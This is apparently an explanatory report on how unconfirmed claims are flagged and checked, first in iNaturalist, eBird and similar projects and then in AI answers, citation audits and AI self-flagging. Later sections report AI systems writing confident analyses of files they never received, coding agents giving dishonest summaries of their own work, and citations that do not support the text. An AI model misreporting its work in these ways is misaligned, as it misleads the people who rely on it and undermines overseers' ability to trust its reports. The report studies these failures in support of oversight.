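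The researchers also trained models on equal numbers of pictures of each species. These models mistook each of the two zebras for the other about equally often, so their mistakes looked less like the volunteers'. They were slightly worse on easy pictures but often better on the hardest ones. A balanced model may be better for checking volunteers even when it is less accurate overall, because it is more likely to disagree with the volunteers when they are wrong.

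## iNaturalist and eBird: marking records as unconfirmed

Snapshot Serengeti used volunteers' votes to identify doubtful pictures, which its own researchers then dealt with. Two much larger projects, iNaturalist for all wildlife and eBird for birds, flag individual records as unconfirmed and keep them out of the data that most scientists use. iNaturalist treats a record as unconfirmed until people agree on it, while eBird accepts a record unless something about it is unusual.

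### From "Needs ID" to "Research Grade"

An iNaturalist record is usually a photo with a date and a place. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, explain how it loses its flag:

1. The observer uploads the photo and can suggest a name for the organism.
2. The site labels the record "Needs ID", or "Casual" if it lacks a date or place or shows a captive animal or garden plant.
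3. Other users add their own identifications.
4. When at least two people have identified the organism and more than two thirds of them agree on the species, the label changes to "Research Grade".

Every week iNaturalist sends its openly licensed Research Grade records, but not its "Needs ID" records, to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that researchers around the world use.

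Research Grade requires more than two thirds of identifiers to agree, so two out of two or three out of four is enough, but two out of three is not. A single dissenter can put the flag back on a record that only two people had agreed on. If the first two people choose the same wrong species and don't change their minds, five others have to choose the right one for it to be accepted, because four out of six is exactly two thirds. An expert's vote counts the same as anyone else's, although Callaghan and colleagues note that most of the people who identify records are experienced.

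The observer's vote counts too. Someone who can't identify a beetle may upload it without a name, see a stranger call it a particular species, and click to agree, which makes the record Research Grade. If the observer would have agreed with any name, the second vote adds no evidence. The user gernotkunz, commenting on iNaturalist's plan for its accuracy experiments, guessed that 80–90% of wrong Research Grade species names arise this way. Another user, tonyrebelo, replied that an observer who is told the genus can often work out the species. Both may be right, but no one can tell from the vote alone whether the observer worked out the species or just accepted the name.

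### eBird's filters

The Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs eBird, where birdwatchers list the species they found on an outing and how many of each. Most sightings come without a photo, so other people can't identify the bird again. The flag depends instead on how surprising the report is:

1. A local expert writes a filter for the area. For each species and time of year, it sets the highest count that eBird will accept without review. For a bird that nobody expects, the limit is zero.
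2. If an observer enters a count above the limit, the software flags it and asks for details, such as a description, photo or sound recording.
3. A volunteer reviewer who knows the area's birds looks at the evidence and may write to the observer.
4. The reviewer confirms the record or leaves it unconfirmed. An unconfirmed record stays on the observer's personal list but out of the public data.

For example, a filter for upstate New York would accept a scarlet tanager in June but flag one in January, when the species is in South America. Reviewers can also question a record that the filter accepted, if they happen to notice it.

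*Data validation in citizen science* (Bonter and Cooper, 2012) describes a similar system in Project FeederWatch, a winter survey of birds at North American feeders. Participants who enter an unexpected species or count immediately get a message asking them to check it. This deals with slips such as typing 100 for 10 without involving an expert. If the participant stands by the report, it goes to a reviewer.

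Anyone can follow the checking procedure that these systems give observers. But people who know the local birds had to set the limits for flagging a report, and they also have to decide whether a blurred photo shows a tanager. Flagging saves these experts from reading millions of ordinary reports, so a few of them can cover a large area.

### The accuracy experiments

In January 2024 iNaturalist began a series of experiments to estimate how often its records have the right name. For the first, staff drew 1,000 records at random and looked for people qualified to check them. Candidates needed at least three "improving" identifications of the organism, meaning they were the first to suggest a name that other users later agreed with. Staff asked 1,232 candidates to identify each record in their batch as precisely as they could. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations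 to be 95% correct!* reports that 887 took part and covered 96% of the sample, with an average of four validators per record.

Staff then compared the validators' names with the name already on the record. They scored the record as:

- correct, if the validators gave the same name or a more precise one;
- incorrect, if the validators named something else, or said that the evidence did not justify such a precise name;
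- uncertain, if the validators could offer only a broader name without disagreeing, if they contradicted one another, or if nobody qualified replied.

| Round | Records in sample | Research Grade records scored correct | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | 95% | – |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | 97% | Validators had experience of the organism on the same continent |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | 95% | Larger sample |
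| May 2024 | 10,000 | 95% | Validators usually had experience in the same country |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | 91% | Staff contacted about 1,000 fewer validators |

The first sample contained 534 Research Grade records, of which 13 were incorrect and 14 uncertain. Eight of the 13 were identified as the wrong organism, and three were identified more precisely than the photo could support. The other two combined photos of unrelated organisms in one record. iNaturalist estimated that about 350,000 of its records had this fault and added a question that lets users vote such records out. Seeing that one photo shows a frog and the next a flower takes no knowledge of zoology, so this is one of the few errors on the site that a procedure alone can catch.

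The drop to 91% in December 2025 does not mean that the records got worse. Validators found around 5,000 Research Grade records correct and 76, or about 1%, incorrect, according to results on the same blog page as Loarie's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). Another 450 or so were "uncertain", which according to staff meant that no qualified person had reviewed them in time, not that anyone doubted the name. Callaghan and colleagues nevertheless describe the identifications of these 8% as uncertain. Readers can easily mistake an unconfirmed flag for evidence of doubt when it only shows that nobody has reviewed the record.

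A sixth round in early 2026 again used 10,000 records. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum discussion of the results, a user noticed that recent records had higher shares of incorrect and uncertain names. Others replied that people have had more time to correct older records. If so, scientists who use last month's records are using data that has been checked less than the average suggests.

### What the flag is worth

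In the February 2024 round, 97% of Research Grade records were correct, against 79% of those marked "Needs ID". So 3% of the unflagged records and 21% of the flagged ones were not confirmed as correct. If the two groups were equal in size, the flagged half would hold

21 ÷ (21 + 3) = 7/8

of the problems. The result depends on how many records carry the flag. If only a quarter of them did, the flagged records would hold 70% of the problems, and if three quarters did, about 95%. The same sum would work for any unconfirmed flag, including one that an AI system puts on its own claims, but only after someone has measured the error rate on both sides of it.

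Treating all of these as errors is a simplification, because uncertain records also count as not correct. They made up about 3% of the Research Grade group in that round, which could be nearly all of the records counted as not correct in that group. If so, the flagged half would hold an even larger share of the real mistakes, unless most of the 21% counted as not correct there were also uncertain.

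The flag also covers many correct records, which the seven eighths figure doesn't show. Of every 100 flagged records, about 79 were correct, so a researcher who drops them all loses 79 good records to avoid 21 doubtful ones. Some of the 79 are too broad to be much use, though, since a record that says only "insect" is correct if the photo shows any insect. The experiments measured this separately as precision, which is 1 divided by the number of species the name could cover, so a genus of four species scores 25%. In the first round, Research Grade records had an average precision of 99%, but adding the "Needs ID" records lowered it to 75%.

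The difference between the two groups was smaller for wild plants in Western Australia. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes a 2025 study by Thomas Mesaglio and colleagues, in which 50 experts checked iNaturalist records. Research Grade names were 97% accurate, and the rest, which were flagged as unconfirmed, were 88% accurate. If the two groups were the same size, the flagged group would contain 80% of the errors. The experts also gave species names to more than 2,400 vaguely labelled plants, which flagging alone could not have done.

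### How far to trust the 95%

When a user asked after the first round, staff confirmed that validators could see the earlier identifications. Validators could also see one another's. Staff said this would not affect the estimate as long as the validators knew their organisms, and later added that validators' mistakes could just as well make the estimate too low as too high. That is unconvincing when an unsure validator goes along with the name on the page, because doing so can count a wrong record as correct, which only raises the estimate.

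The rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Suppose that 5% of names are wrong and that each of four validators, working independently, accepts a wrong name 40% of the time. All four would accept about 3% of the wrong names and all four would reject 13%. They would contradict one another on the remaining 84%, which is about 4% of all records. In the first two rounds, validators contradicted one another on only 1.6% and 1.2% of records. So either fewer than 5% of names were wrong, validators rarely accepted wrong names, or they followed one another. The last is possible, since tonyrebelo admitted telling another participant that the name he had agreed to was out of date.

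iNaturalist ran a blind test of its identifications in 2017. Loarie (2017), in *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, proposed recruiting outside experts and giving them a version of the site that hid everyone else's identifications. After more than 3,000 expert identifications, iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update* reported that 92% of the names were correct. The sample was not limited to Research Grade records, so the closest comparison from January 2024 is the estimate for Research Grade and "Needs ID" records together, which was 90% correct and 5% uncertain. The samples are seven years apart and the methods differ, but the comparison gives no sign that seeing existing names raised the later estimate by much.

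Blind checking also causes mistakes. One of the 2017 experts thought he had made more errors than usual because he couldn't read the observer's notes on habitat or scent. He also sometimes identified the wrong plant when a photo showed several.

The 2017 test supports Goldman's view that track records are a novice's best evidence. For each record, staff looked at the identifiers' past work on that group of organisms. They counted a success when an identifier had been the first to suggest a name that others accepted, and a failure when others had overruled them. Their model estimated that a name was 99% likely to be right if its identifiers had 200 successes and no failures between them, and 62% likely if they had ten of each. But success depended on other users' agreement, so one commenter pointed out that an expert who kept correcting a popular mistake would be marked as failing while the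 people repeating it were marked as succeeding.

Validators are chosen on the same kind of track record, which sometimes selects people who lack the expertise needed. In the forum thread *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a Tasmanian user said they must have been chosen as an expert on several groups of species across Australia. Tasmania has only a few species in each group, so they are easy to tell apart there, but on the mainland the user could name only the genus. Such answers count as uncertain and don't harm the accuracy estimate, provided that validators admit what they don't know. iNaturalist (2024) acknowledged that some users suspected validators of agreeing with species names they couldn't have worked out themselves.

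The average is also a poor guide to accuracy for difficult organisms, because most iNaturalist records show common species. Half of the first sample belonged to species or groups with more than 16,000 records each, and a user who looked through its 12 African animals considered nine of them unmistakable. In the March 2024 round, only 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct (plausible range 68–91%). Across all rounds up to December 2025, the figure for rare North American insects was 76% (64–85%). Conservation decisions often depend on rare species, but iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reported that its samples of them were still too small for confident estimates after four rounds and 22,000 records.

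### What a filter for the unusual misses

A filter like eBird's flags only reports that look odd. Suppose a Pacific loon, a rare visitor, joins six common loons on a lake in Vermont, and the observer counts it as a seventh. The filter accepts the count, and no reviewer sees it. Swanson and colleagues pointed out this gap. Observers can also mistake one common species for another without triggering a flag. Downy and hairy woodpeckers look much alike and visit the same feeders all winter, so FeederWatch's filter accepts either name.

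iNaturalist has measured how accurate such flags are. In 2023 iNaturalist introduced a model that predicts where each species lives, and used it to rank 2.1 million dragonfly records by how out of place they were. Staff sent the 223 strangest to Dennis Paulson, a dragonfly expert, who found that 197 of them (88%) had the wrong name. In a similar test with 500,000 hoverfly records, 267 of the strangest 365 (73%) were wrong.

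An expert who follows up these flags rarely wastes time. But if even 1% of the 2.1 million dragonfly records were wrong, there would be 21,000 errors, and the 197 would be less than 1% of them. Staff could catch more errors by flagging more records, but the expert would then have to check more correct ones. No setting would pick out a record in which one common local species was mistaken for another.

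iNaturalist later gave all users a way to list unusual records. In the comments on iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*, a user named muir asked what share of the errors from the accuracy experiments would also count as "not expected nearby". The answer would be a good estimate of the filter's catch rate, because the validators found those errors in a random sample and not by looking for oddities.

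Paulson's other 26 records show why a person has to make the final decision. Some were real discoveries, such as a slaty skimmer in Colorado, outside its known range. Others seemed unusual only because the model had few records from places like Haiti. Automatically deleting every unusual record would have removed the dragonfly records that scientists most wanted.

People also use location to decide which species they have seen, which makes their errors harder to find. A user commenting on the 2023 model gave the example of California's three species of *Pseudacris* tree frog. He doubted that anyone can reliably tell them apart by appearance, yet nearly all the identifications on iNaturalist match a published range map. If the map is wrong, the identifications will be wrong in the same places, and a filter based on those records won't flag them.

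In the Western Australian study, 83% of the misidentified plants were labeled as another species in the same genus, which is a typical plausible error. A location filter could catch some of these errors, because many related species live in different places. Where related species grow together, only someone who knows the plants is likely to notice the mistake.

### Birds and plants named by an app

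Birdwatchers increasingly identify birds with Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab that lists the birds it recognises through the microphone. eBird asks people to report only birds they have identified themselves and to treat Merlin's answer as a suggestion. The filter can't enforce this, so a beginner can copy a list of 20 species from the app into eBird without having seen or knowingly heard most of them.

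The Merlin app uses eBird's data to favour species that are likely at the user's location and time of year. This makes it more accurate, but its misidentifications also tend to be plausible for the place and season. For example, it might identify a mockingbird's imitation of a local species as that species. Several beginners using the app under the same tree could then all report the same absent bird because of the same error.

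iNaturalist's image-recognition model works in a similar way, and its figures show both effects. Its first suggestion was right 75% of the time on the photo alone and 87% of the time once it took account of location. By default, though, the site offers only species that it expects nearby, and in 6% of cases the right one was not among them. An observer who picks from the list in one of those cases is certain to choose a wrong species that looks perfectly normal for the area. During the March 2024 round, a validator came across a bracket fungus to which an inexperienced user had given a species name by accepting the model's suggestion. The validator thought that the photo showed too little to identify even the family.

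Marking every record that software had named is one possible remedy, but it would flag experts' records as well as beginners'. Users discussing the same round pointed out that experts also accept the model's suggestions, because clicking is quicker than typing a Latin name on a phone. It would be better to ask observers what they saw or heard that rules out similar species, as eBird's reviewers can. Merlin keeps its recordings, so an expert often has something to listen to. But reviewers normally ask only about birds that the filter has flagged, and most of Merlin's mistakes are unlikely to be among them.

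## AI answers that cite their sources

An eBird reviewer can ask a birdwatcher what they saw, but someone who asks an AI system a question usually gets links to sources instead. A chatbot may include a few in its answer, and a research agent, which searches the web many times before it writes, may include dozens in a report. Readers without expertise can use these links to check the text, but only if the linked pages support its claims.

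### Two ways to attach a citation

A language model can answer many questions from what it learned in training, but it keeps no record of where it learned each fact. Developers add citations in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches first:

1. It turns the question into search queries and collects pages.
2. It picks out the passages that seem most relevant.
3. The model reads the question and the passages together, writes an answer, and marks each sentence with the passage it should have come from.

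In post-hoc citation, the model writes the answer first. Software then searches for each claim and attaches the page that matches it best.

Suppose someone asks when a lighthouse got electric light. With the post-hoc method, the model writes "1926" from memory and the software then attaches a tourist board's page about the lighthouse. The page might give the date as 1931 or not mention electricity, and the citation would look the same to the reader. Searching first makes citations that don't support the answer less likely, but the model can still write a sentence from general knowledge and cite the closest passage it found, as probably happened in Wiki Education's audit.

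A page that the software finds afterwards may still support the claim and so pass a support check. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software was searching for agreement. If 3% of web pages on a subject repeat a certain false claim and the software searches 50 of them, the chance that at least one repeats the claim is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. On Goldman's analysis, a supporting page adds little if the software would probably have found one anyway. To guard against this, an overseer would also have to look for pages that contradict the claim, which a list of citations doesn't help with.

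### Citation precision and recall

DeepMind's GopherCite was one of the first large models to support its answers with exact quotations from web pages. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick and colleagues (2022) reported that human raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that needed longer explanations. They also showed that a supported answer can be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

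Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures that most later audits use in some form:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences needing support that their cited pages fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that help to support the sentence they are attached to.

Here is an invented answer about the lighthouse, with five sentences and six citations to pages A to D.

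| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Sentence supported? | Good citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871. | A | A gives the date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 42 metres tall. | A, B | A gives the height, B doesn't | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It got electric light in 1926. | C | C describes the lamp but gives no date | No | 0 of 1 |
| Storms damaged it in 1889 and 1953. | B, D | B reports the first storm, D the second | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
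| About 8,000 people visit each year. | None | – | No | – |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are good, so precision is 67%. If the system deleted the sentence about visitors, recall would rise to 75%, although the rest of the answer would be no better. Neither measure shows whether the sentences are true. Page A may have the wrong opening date, and the visitor figure may be right.

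In the 2023 study, human raters checked four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed them (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The engines whose answers the raters found most fluent and useful tended to have the worst citations, so judging an answer by how well it reads can mislead. All four engines have since changed a great deal or closed.

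### Medical and news answers

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system called SourceCheckup to test citations in medical answers. A language model splits each answer into single statements and compares them with the cited pages. The researchers used it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

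Those failures were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of failing, 66% of answers would have had at least one failure even with only three statements per answer (1 − 0.7³). The actual share was under half. An overseer who finds one bad citation should therefore check the rest of that answer closely.

Newer models have replaced all seven, but even if they passed a support check every time, the check would be incomplete. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the reader's situation. A parent might ask about a medicine for a small child and get an accurate summary of a trial in adults. Careful reading may be enough to notice the mismatch, but judging how much it matters takes medical knowledge.

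The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant problems with sourcing in 31% and with accuracy in 20%.

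Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18% rather than 31%. The 31% also includes answers that gave no sources, so it isn't the share of answers whose citations failed a support check. Between an earlier round run by the BBC alone and this one, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Newer versions have since replaced the assistants in this study.

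The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some of the references as "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the text. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, including one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The test may have encouraged this, because each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. When a Georgian broadcaster's site had nothing on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

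Anyone could have noticed the mumps article, but it took journalists who knew the sources to spot other problems. Perplexity told Radio France that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility, citing a column that did make that point, but as satire. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a site that Czech journalists recognised as one their country's military intelligence had linked to Russian disinformation. Both citations could pass a check that the source exists and supports the claim.

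### Reports by research agents

Research agents write long reports that an organisation might otherwise commission from a consultant. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Their software extracted each cited claim, opened the link, and asked a language model whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. This table gives the results for six of the models.

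| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Checking only whether the links worked would have exposed very few of these failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most dead links of the 11 commercial models, but dead links could account for only about 11% of its unsupported claims. They account for almost none of GPT-5.4's.

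The leading models in this test have also been superseded, but newer models do not necessarily cite better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. One possible reason is how much the agents read. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that a model with many passages to combine loses track of which information came from which passage.

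Other audits give quite different figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy in a 2025 benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 test with 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Scoring rules probably explain much of the gap, since Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same 2025 benchmark. They scored a claim as a failure if the cited page didn't mention it or the judging model was unsure. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. So the 39–77% range is a strict measure of support. They call it "factual accuracy", but a true claim fails if the cited page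 doesn't contain it.

Audits that check only whether sources exist can make citations seem more reliable than they are. *BizSage* (2026), a paper presenting a new business-research agent, compared that agent's citations with those of its rivals. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented citations in 20 literature surveys, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The new agent had no invented citations among 894, according to its makers, who had an interest in the result.

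### Where the source gets lost

A research agent is often several programs that pass notes to one another. One searches and summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They took three leading open-source research agents and checked sentences from each program against the material it had received. A sentence could go wrong in four ways:

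- nothing in the material fully supported it;
- the support came from a note that had already lost its source;
- the material supported it, but the program left out the citation;
- the program cited some of the sources it needed and omitted others.

Programs that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the program that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were sentences that its material didn't support, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. A sentence that fails verification in such a report is therefore more likely to have a lost or incomplete citation than to be made up.

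Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original passages instead of another program's notes. These two simple changes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse in other respects.

An overseer could trace a lost source by reading the agent's log of what it opened and wrote at each step, but these logs are often not public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the logs or settings needed to reproduce a run.

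### Do people open the sources?

Most people who search the web don't open the sources of AI answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. Google put an AI summary at the top of about 18% of their searches. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. The figure may be a little higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources.

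People report checking far more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. In the institute's 2026 survey, which GIJN (the Global Investigative Journalism Network) quotes, the share was 42% among people who get news from chatbots. If a third of users clicked even half the time, the overall rate would be at least 16%. The surveys and the Pew study covered different people, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

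Low click rates are not always a problem, since someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to check the answer. An overseer has more reason to, but asking people to judge an answer may not be enough to make them open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students clicked on or hovered over fewer than 25% of each chatbot's references. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with a chatbot whose references were often poor. The sample was very small, and the chatbots dated from mid-2025.

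Requiring people to approve an AI's work may not make them check it either. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, tested CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review the scientific literature. It pauses three times for a person to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (35%) gave a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

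This is weak evidence about behaviour. Islam and colleagues point out that participants were describing an attitude, and that some may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three built into the system. The study also didn't measure the summaries' accuracy, so the trust may have been justified. But an obvious weakness of the design is that users can pass each checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest that the most important checkpoints should require users to open a source or confirm particular claims against it. They cite earlier research in which people relied less on faulty AI advice when the software made them think first, but liked the software less.

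Experts skip these checks too. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they had little guidance on checking citations, and several had not considered citations a major concern until AI-generated references became common. Some would check only the citations that seemed most important. That saves time, but a reviewer needs to know the field to tell which ones those are.

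In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge asked the clerk of a federal appeals court about one of them, and the clerk confirmed that no such case existed and that its number belonged to another. The judge later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. If the brief had instead cited a real ruling but attributed to the court an argument it had rejected, the clerk would have found the case, and perhaps the quoted words in it, but it would probably have taken a lawyer to notice the error.

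### Handing the check to another model

If people won't read the sources, software might do it for them. Meta's SIDE system, which Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, describe, was an early attempt to do this for Wikipedia. For each cited sentence, it worked as follows:

1. It split the cited page into passages, scored how well each one supported the sentence, and kept the highest score.
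2. It searched a collection of 134 million web pages for alternatives and scored those in the same way.
3. If an alternative scored higher than the existing citation, it suggested the alternative to an editor.

Editors could then start with the lowest-scoring citations. SIDE learned to score citations by comparing Wikipedia's existing ones with other pages from its own searches. This training relied on the assumption that the editors' choices were usually better, and it included no examples of failed citations.

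Petroni and colleagues tested the ranking on citations that editors had tagged "failed verification" and citations from Wikipedia's best articles. With a cautious setting, SIDE caught 15% of the failed citations, and about 90% of its flags were correct. At those rates, if there were 1,000 failed citations, it would catch 150, miss 850, and wrongly flag about 17 others. Checking the flagged citations would be a good use of an editor's limited time, but the catch rate is low. Part of the task was also easy, because many failed citations linked to a general page, such as a newspaper's home page. A program that only counted the slashes in the address did surprisingly well.

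In the human part of the test, paid workers compared each sentence with one passage that SIDE had chosen from the source, so they couldn't see evidence elsewhere in it. Their agreement on whether the passage supported the sentence was only slightly better than chance (0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Petroni and colleagues then re-examined 136 citations for which the workers had found no evidence. Only 41% of the sources had none. About 30% fully supported the sentence, in one passage or several, and most of the rest gave partial support or had the evidence in a picture or behind a paywall.

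Current checkers use general-purpose language models and do better. The model in SourceCheckup agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a statement. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort sentences into six categories, and it matched the human verdict on 38 of 50 (76%). With so few sentences, the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. Choosing among six categories was also harder than making a yes-or-no judgement, and the people disagreed with one another too. Neither model is among today's best, so a checker built now would probably score higher.

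A checker that is right 88% of the time can still be useful. Suppose a report has 200 cited sentences, 40 of them unsupported, and the checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported sentences. It will flag 35 of the unsupported sentences and 19 of the supported ones. A person then has to read the sources for 54 sentences instead of 200. If that person makes no mistakes, the only unsupported sentences left are 5 of the 146 that the checker passed, or about 3%. An organisation that deleted every flagged sentence without reading the sources would lose 19 supported ones.

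### When the writer and the checker share errors

The calculation assumes that the checker catches this writer's errors at its average rate. But the checker may have learned from much the same text as the writer. If that text says the lighthouse got electric light in 1926, the writer may add the date without a source, and the checker may treat a page that says only "in the 1920s" as support for it. Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that language models used as judges tend to favour their own output.

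Suppose that 20 of the 40 unsupported sentences come from a belief like this, and the checker catches only half of those 20. It now flags 28 of the 40 and leaves 12 in the report. The share of unsupported sentences among those it passes rises from about 3% to 8%. The overseer would see 47 flags instead of 54, but a better report could just as easily have caused that drop.

In Hirsch and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini both wrote and judged the chapters for one of the research agents, MS-Agent. It found mistakes in 62% of the sentences, so a model can detect errors in its own writing. But any errors it made as both writer and judge would be among the other 38%, which it passed as correct. The human check on the judge's accuracy used only sentences from AI-Q, so it can't show how many of these shared errors there were.

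A checker from another developer should help, for the same reason that a differently trained model was better at catching volunteers' mistakes about zebras. The checker should also open the original page, because if it compares the report with the agent's notes instead, it will miss every mistake already in the notes.

An overseer can test for shared errors by taking a random sample of the sentences that the checker passed and reading their sources. In the example, a sample of 50 would contain one or two bad sentences on average if the checker's errors were independent of the writer's, and about four if the two shared errors. One sample would often be too small to distinguish these cases, but an organisation that sampled every report would be able to within a few months. The readers would need no expertise for sources in plain language, but they would have to judge each sentence before seeing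 the checker's verdict.

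## AI systems that mark their own uncertain claims

The second half of the proposal is for the AI system to mark the claims it has not confirmed, which could save the overseer much of this reading. On Wikipedia and iNaturalist, people flag claims that others have made. When an AI system flags its own claims, the same system produces both the errors and the flags, so the overseer has to find out how far to trust the flags.

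### Three kinds of flag

A system can express doubt by reporting what it did, giving a probability or declining to answer. An overseer has to test each one differently.

| Flag | Example | How an overseer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an action | "I did not open this source" | Compare it with a log of what the system did |
| Stated probability | "80% likely" | Collect many such statements and find out how many were true |
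| Refusal | "I don't know" | Ask questions with known answers and count the right answers, wrong answers and refusals |

An AI system's reports of its own actions are the easiest claims to verify without expertise. The software that runs the system can log every page and file the system opens, and anyone can check whether a cited source is in the log. The log has to come from that software, because a list the model writes itself is another claim to verify. The log shows only that the system opened a source, so someone still has to check whether the source supports the claim.

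An overseer who has no log can test whether a system reports missing inputs by asking it to summarise an attachment and leaving the attachment out. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which the company's 2025 model o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, treats made-up inputs as a separate failure from made-up facts. An overseer may need expertise to recognise a made-up fact, but not to know whether they attached a file.

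Coding agents also report on their own work, and a manager who can't read code may have little else to judge it by. In at least one test, newer models report much more honestly, though they still give some dishonest summaries. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's published test results, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries were dishonest (about one in 22), compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

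### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, of the claims it gives a certain probability, that share turns out to be true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, credits this definition to the statistician A. P. Dawid and illustrates it with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. One false claim doesn't show that an 80% probability was a bad estimate, since one in five such claims should be false.

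If a system is calibrated, about eight of every ten claims it marks 80% should be true. But ten claims are too few to test this. A calibrated system would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time, and a system that was right only 60% of the time would get eight or more right about 17% of the time. With 500 claims, the share of true ones would usually fall within 3.5 percentage points of the real rate. As with a catch rate, someone has to know independently which of the 500 are true.

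Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten equal groups and found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although the question format mattered.

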